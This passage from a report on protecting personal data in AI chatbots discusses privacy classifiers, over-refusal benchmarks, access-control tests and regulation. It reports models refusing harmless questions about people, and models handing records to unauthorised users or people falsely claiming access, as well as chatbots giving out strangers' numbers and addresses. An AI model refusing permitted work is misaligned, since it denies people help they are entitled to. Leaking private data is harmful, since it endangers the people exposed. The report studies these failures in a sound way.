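| Qwen2-VL | Yuan and colleagues | 4% / 4% | 48% / 4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Yuan and colleagues | 4% / 4% | 64% / 16% |

One question is worth four percentage points, so small differences aren't meaningful. The two teams also classified partial refusals differently. If a model replied that it didn't know Harry Potter's passport number, Yuan and colleagues counted a partial refusal, while Röttger and colleagues accepted replies saying that such a question has no sensible answer.

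All of these models are now old. AIMS's *XSTest*, a Stanford lab's page based on responses from 81 models, lists the test as saturated, which usually means that it no longer distinguishes between the better models. The page gives no separate result for privacy.

Even a perfect score on XSTest would be little evidence that a model would help the process server. The test's safe questions had to be clearly safe, so its privacy questions avoid real private people. A model could pass all 50 by answering questions about famous and fictional names, and still refuse every legitimate question about anyone else. Refusing to make up a number for James Bond also harms nobody, and a developer might reasonably accept that mistake in exchange for a stricter privacy rule.

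More recent figures for classifiers cover all kinds of harm, not just privacy. Ovalle and colleagues tested several classifiers on 1,716 safe requests, some deliberately close to the line between safe and unsafe. At their default settings, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models flagged about 5% of these requests and Mistral's Shieldstral flagged 17%. Qwen3Guard flagged 6% in loose mode and 29% in strict mode.

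### Why most flags would be wrong

Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in most products, so even a false-positive rate of 5% can flag many harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 66% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the rates of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Qwen3.8-27B in the test that Reflection built for Iris Content Guard.

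- Harmful requests caught: 1,000 × 0.66 = 660
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950
- Share of flags that are right: 660 / (660 + 49,950) ≈ 1.3%

In Reflection's test, about 92% of the flags at these rates were right, because 46% of the requests were harmful. The rates cover 14 kinds of harm, so the rates for privacy alone may differ. The figure of one harmful request in 1,000 is also an assumption. If one request in 100 were harmful, about 12% of the flags would be right, and if one in 10,000 were harmful, 0.13% would be.

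Better recall would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful requests at the same false-positive rate, only 2% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at 66% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.066%, or one harmless request in 1,500.

The harm from these false alarms depends on what the operator does with them. If employees spent a minute on each flagged request among the million, they would need about 840 hours. If the chatbot automatically refused flagged requests, it would turn away 50,000 people with harmless ones. A milder response is to give a business number or a public office address and withhold personal details. That would satisfy many people who want a plumber or a councillor, but not the process server.

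An operator can also screen requests with a classifier that needs little compute and send only the ones it flags to a better classifier. Suppose the first catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the second catches 80% of the harmful requests it receives and flags 5% of the harmless ones. Together they would catch 760 of the 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so 13% of the final flags would be right. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the second classifier is as accurate on requests the first wrongly flagged as on other harmless requests, when both might well wrongly flag, for example, a polite request for a plumber's mobile number.

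### Letting the operator write the rule

An operator whose classifier has no suitable privacy rule can switch to one that follows a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about how the policy applies to a text before labeling it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one in an internal test. These figures understate accuracy on a single policy, because the testers supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct label for every policy. If there were ten policies and errors on them were independent, an accuracy of about 93% on each would produce 46% overall. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so accuracy on a single policy could be higher or lower than 93%.

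Both models had an F1 between 79% and 83% on two public datasets, but neither dataset has a privacy category. The report also gives scores above 90% for personal data. Those scores measure how safely the models respond when people use them as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. They do not measure how well the models classify other text.

Shieldstral is much smaller, with 3 billion parameters. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message asks for a private person's address. Shieldstral then computes a number for "yes" and another for "no", z₁ and z₀, and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

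score = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀)

By default, a score of at least 0.5 counts as a violation. To train Shieldstral to follow unfamiliar rules, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (*Shieldstral*, 2026) had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. They then trained Shieldstral to answer "yes" when asked whether the text broke the first rule and "no" when asked about the second.

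On a set of rules that the researchers had designed separately, a version of the model trained only on public datasets caught 46% of violations. Adding the rewritten texts to the training data raised recall to 95%, but precision fell from 91% to 76%. The researchers then merged several versions of the model, which raised precision to 92% but lowered recall to 86%.

The main test of Shieldstral on unfamiliar rules has 52 narrow categories, including doxxing. The final Shieldstral had an overall F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The privacy column in the table covers PII disclosure, doxxing, trade secrets and identity theft.

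| Classifier | F1, privacy | F1, doxxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 96.7% | 80.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.4% | 93.4% |
| Shieldstral | 93.3% | 87.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 69.8% | 40.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 54.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.0% | 48.9% |

ShieldGemma's standard policy does not mention privacy, and it caught under 5% of violations in the GDPR test. It can also take a different policy, and its score here suggests that the researchers gave it the privacy question. The GDPR items were subtler, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they support the idea that the missing rule explains much of ShieldGemma's earlier failure. The researchers treat the last three classifiers in the table as having fixed policies. Such a classifier is marked wrong whenever it flags text that breaks some other rule, so its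 score is a poor guide to how well it applies its own policy.

The high scores at the top of the table should also be read with caution. Language models wrote and checked the test items, and the items meant to receive a "no" are still harmful in some other way. For example, Calvi and colleagues use a text about kidnapping as a "no" item for the rule on physical violence. The test therefore measures whether a classifier can tell one harm from another, but not how often a privacy rule would flag someone who wants a dentist's number, which is the error rate an operator most needs to know.

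Shieldstral did worse in another company's test, by Ovalle and colleagues, catching only 40% of harmful requests of all kinds with false alarms limited to 5%. They gave it a policy with 14 categories, which may suit it less well than a single question. Shieldstral also did worse in some languages than others, with F1 scores on requests of 91% in English, 78% in Arabic and 56% in Indonesian across two multilingual datasets.

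gpt-oss-safeguard has different costs. To catch 66% of harmful requests at the 5% limit, the smaller model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens of reasoning per item. At its low-effort setting it wrote 146 tokens and caught 41%, although the two runs used different software builds, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI acknowledges that the models are slow and expensive to run on everything. For its own similar system, it uses smaller classifiers to choose what to examine, and sometimes finishes the examination after the user has received an answer. That could help to catch a repeat offender, but it can't take back an address.

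OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat a model that works from a written policy. But a written policy is a sensible place for most operators to start, because they can change it in an afternoon and test it on a few hundred of their own users' requests.

### Telling the system who is asking

A system can't tell Anna's caseworker from her former husband unless it knows who is asking and what information that person is allowed to have. Two benchmarks test whether language models can use such facts. One has models apply privacy law, and the other uses a company's staff records.

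For *PrivaCI-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 examples of information passing from one party to another, drawn from court cases, companies' privacy policies and invented scenarios. They asked six models whether the law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply. The laws were the GDPR, the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's AI Act. A small fourth group of examples came from lawsuits recorded by the American Civil Liberties Union.

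The table compares the models' accuracy, when asked directly, with that of a program that always gives the most common answer for the group.

| Group | Cases | Always giving the most common answer | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | 3,137 | 78% | 72% | 92% |
| HIPAA | 211 | 50% | 46% | 89% |
| AI Act | 3,000 | 34% | 50% | 78% |
| ACLU lawsuits | 69 | 84% | 45% | 70% |

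The best GDPR score, from GPT-4o mini, is 14 points better than answering "prohibited" every time. Even that may overstate the model's grasp of the law, because the prohibited cases are real court cases, while the permitted ones are privacy policies and invented scenarios. A model could do well by recognising the type of document. On the ACLU cases, every model did worse than the program.

Instructing the models to reason step by step raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on the GDPR from 80% to 90% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 91% to 48%. Letting models search for relevant legal rules helped on HIPAA but hurt on the GDPR and the AI Act, apparently because the search often returned the wrong rules. The models did best when the researchers gave them the correct sender, recipient, purpose and other facts, and the applicable law. This is encouraging for a company that has those facts, but in a public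 chatbot someone would first have to establish them.

In *Access Denied Inc*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) set a simpler task, closer to Anna's case. They created records for 45,233 employees of a fictitious company and wrote three sets of 3,500 questions about them. For each question, a model received the relevant employee's record, five other records and the access rules. Under these rules, only the employee, their supervisor and the human resources department could see an employee's data.

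The table gives the share of responses that were correct, meaning they supplied the information when the request was authorised and refused when it was not. The last column covers messages that falsely claimed an identity or right of access.

| Model | Authorised | Unauthorised | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-2 | 95.5% | 65.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 57.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
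| Phi-4 | 84.3% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 94.6% | 34.5% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 24.1% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.1% | 10.1% | 3.7% |

Llama 3.3 answered nearly every authorised request correctly, but it usually gave the data to unauthorised users too. An operator who tested only whether staff could get what they needed would have rated it the best of the seven models. GPT-4o mini's errors were mostly invented facts or answers in the wrong format rather than leaks.

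These models are all at least two generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. The rules were also about as simple as such rules can be. An operator would still be taking an unnecessary risk by giving the model the whole record and relying on it not to reveal private details. The charity's database could check who has logged in and release Anna's file only to her caseworker. The model would then have no address to disclose to anyone else, whatever they claimed.

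Fazlija and colleagues accept that ordinary access controls could handle their table of employees, but argue that many real documents mix open and restricted information. Withholding a whole document loses the open parts, and a model may piece together a restricted fact from what remains. They therefore want models to follow access rules as well as databases do. That seems right for a company's internal files but does little for a public chatbot with web search. Its users may be anonymous, and a stranger's address on an open website has no list of people allowed to see it. To verify that someone is a process server or is asking about themselves, the chatbot's owner would have to collect identity documents and then protect another store of personal data.

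### Reviewing a conversation or an account

Some violations become visible only over time, as with the profile of Kalie Robins's daughters. Several current classifiers can use earlier messages as context, and the test by Ovalle and colleagues included conversations with earlier turns.

Counting flags over an account could also reduce false alarms if the classifier's errors are independent from one request to the next. Suppose each of a user's ten requests about people has a 66% chance of being flagged if the user is trying to track someone down, and a 5% chance if not. An operator who acts only after three flags would catch 99.6% of the first group and 1.2% of the second. But the errors won't be independent for the users it is most important to protect from false alarms, such as process servers and reporters, who ask the same kind of question all day. A classifier that wrongly flags one of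 their questions is likely to flag the next nine, so the operator would end up investigating them.

Earlier messages can also show that a request is harmless, if the system keeps enough of them. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a game or a translation exercise, each with 20 requests that were safe within it. DeepSeek-R1 complied with more than 60% of the requests on average, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70%. After the first turn, the models received only the new request and up to four of their own recent replies, so their input soon no longer included the description of the scenario. Its absence may have caused some of the refusals.

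The larger objection to account-level review is that it requires surveillance of users. To notice that someone keeps asking about the same woman, a company has to store whom each user asks about and link those questions. If the woman had fled her former husband and asked the company's chatbot whether he had moved closer, the log would include her question too. An employee could misuse the log, a court could order the company to hand it over, and a hacker could publish it. Deleting it after a few days would limit the damage, but the system would then miss anyone who spread their questions over a longer period. The log also wouldn't include questions people asked another company's chatbot.

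For most products, reviewing the current conversation seems a reasonable compromise because the model already has that text. Keeping a history of whom people ask about is so far much harder to justify, because none of these tests measures how many dangerous users such a history would catch.

### Measures that need no classifier

A developer can remove personal data from the training text so the model has less of it to memorise. This should help most with details that recur, since models reproduce those most often. If a filter had the 98% recall that OpenAI reports for Privacy Filter and its misses were random, it would leave about one copy of a number that occurred 50 times. In practice, a filter that misses one copy because of an unusual format will tend to miss the others too. Filtering also removes useful business numbers unless the filter can tell them from personal ones, and it has no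 effect on what a model finds through web search.

If a model has memorised someone's number, the developer can try unlearning, which adjusts the trained model to stop it reproducing particular material without retraining it from scratch. It is hard to confirm that this worked. A model that no longer completes the original English passage may still complete a translation of it, as Nazare and colleagues found with ordinary models, and a quick check will miss a disclosure that happens once in a thousand attempts. The developer also has to know what to remove, so people must hand over the details they want removed. A later model trained on the same data could memorise them again.

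Limits on search tools address a different route, probably the more important one for home addresses. A company could stop its chatbot from opening people-search sites, the apparent source of some of the addresses Grok gave out. Anyone could still visit those sites, but the chatbot would no longer search them on a user's behalf. Some addresses would still get through, because they also appear in court filings, old club newsletters and property records. Meta could also stop its software from suggesting that users ask who a child in a video is. That would make the software hardly any less useful, an even smaller loss than from limiting search.

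The narrowest measure is to block a name after a complaint. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation. Such a block is easy to build and very reliable for the exact name, but it also affects everyone who shares the name and fails if the user describes the person instead.

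Blocking his name would not have helped Fernando, because Gemini gave out his number without it. Blocking the number would have stopped the calls, but in either case the victim first has to find out about the problem.

### What regulators have asked for

European regulators have mostly focused on training data and people's rights over it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining anyone's data from it, through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. A model that doesn't meet this standard can remain subject to the GDPR, including the rights to object and to have data erased.

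Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviewed Meta's plan to train on European users' public posts before the training began in May 2025. By then, Meta had added a simpler objection form, steps to remove identifying details from the training data, and filters on the model's output. The commission also required a report, due that October, on how well the safeguards worked. The objection form gives less protection to people who appear in someone else's posts, such as a child with no account whose grandmother posts a birthday photo.

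In recommendations published in February 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recognised that retraining a model to erase one person's data can be disproportionate, and treated output filters as a possible alternative. The data then stays in the model, so it can still appear in the output if the filter misses it or if someone runs an openly released model without the filter.

Other orders have protected a chatbot's users rather than the people they ask about. In January 2025, Italy's authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after finding that the company had not adequately explained how it handled that data. The order did not depend on whether DeepSeek's model would give out a stranger's address.

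California is trying to reduce the supply of addresses instead. Under its Delete Act, residents can use a single state website to tell every registered data broker to delete their information, and brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. This could reduce what a chatbot's search finds without using a classifier or blocking any questions. It protects only Californians who file a request, and brokers may keep information that comes from public records, such as property deeds. It also does not erase what models have already memorised from brokers' pages, or remove the posts from which a model could work out where someone lives.
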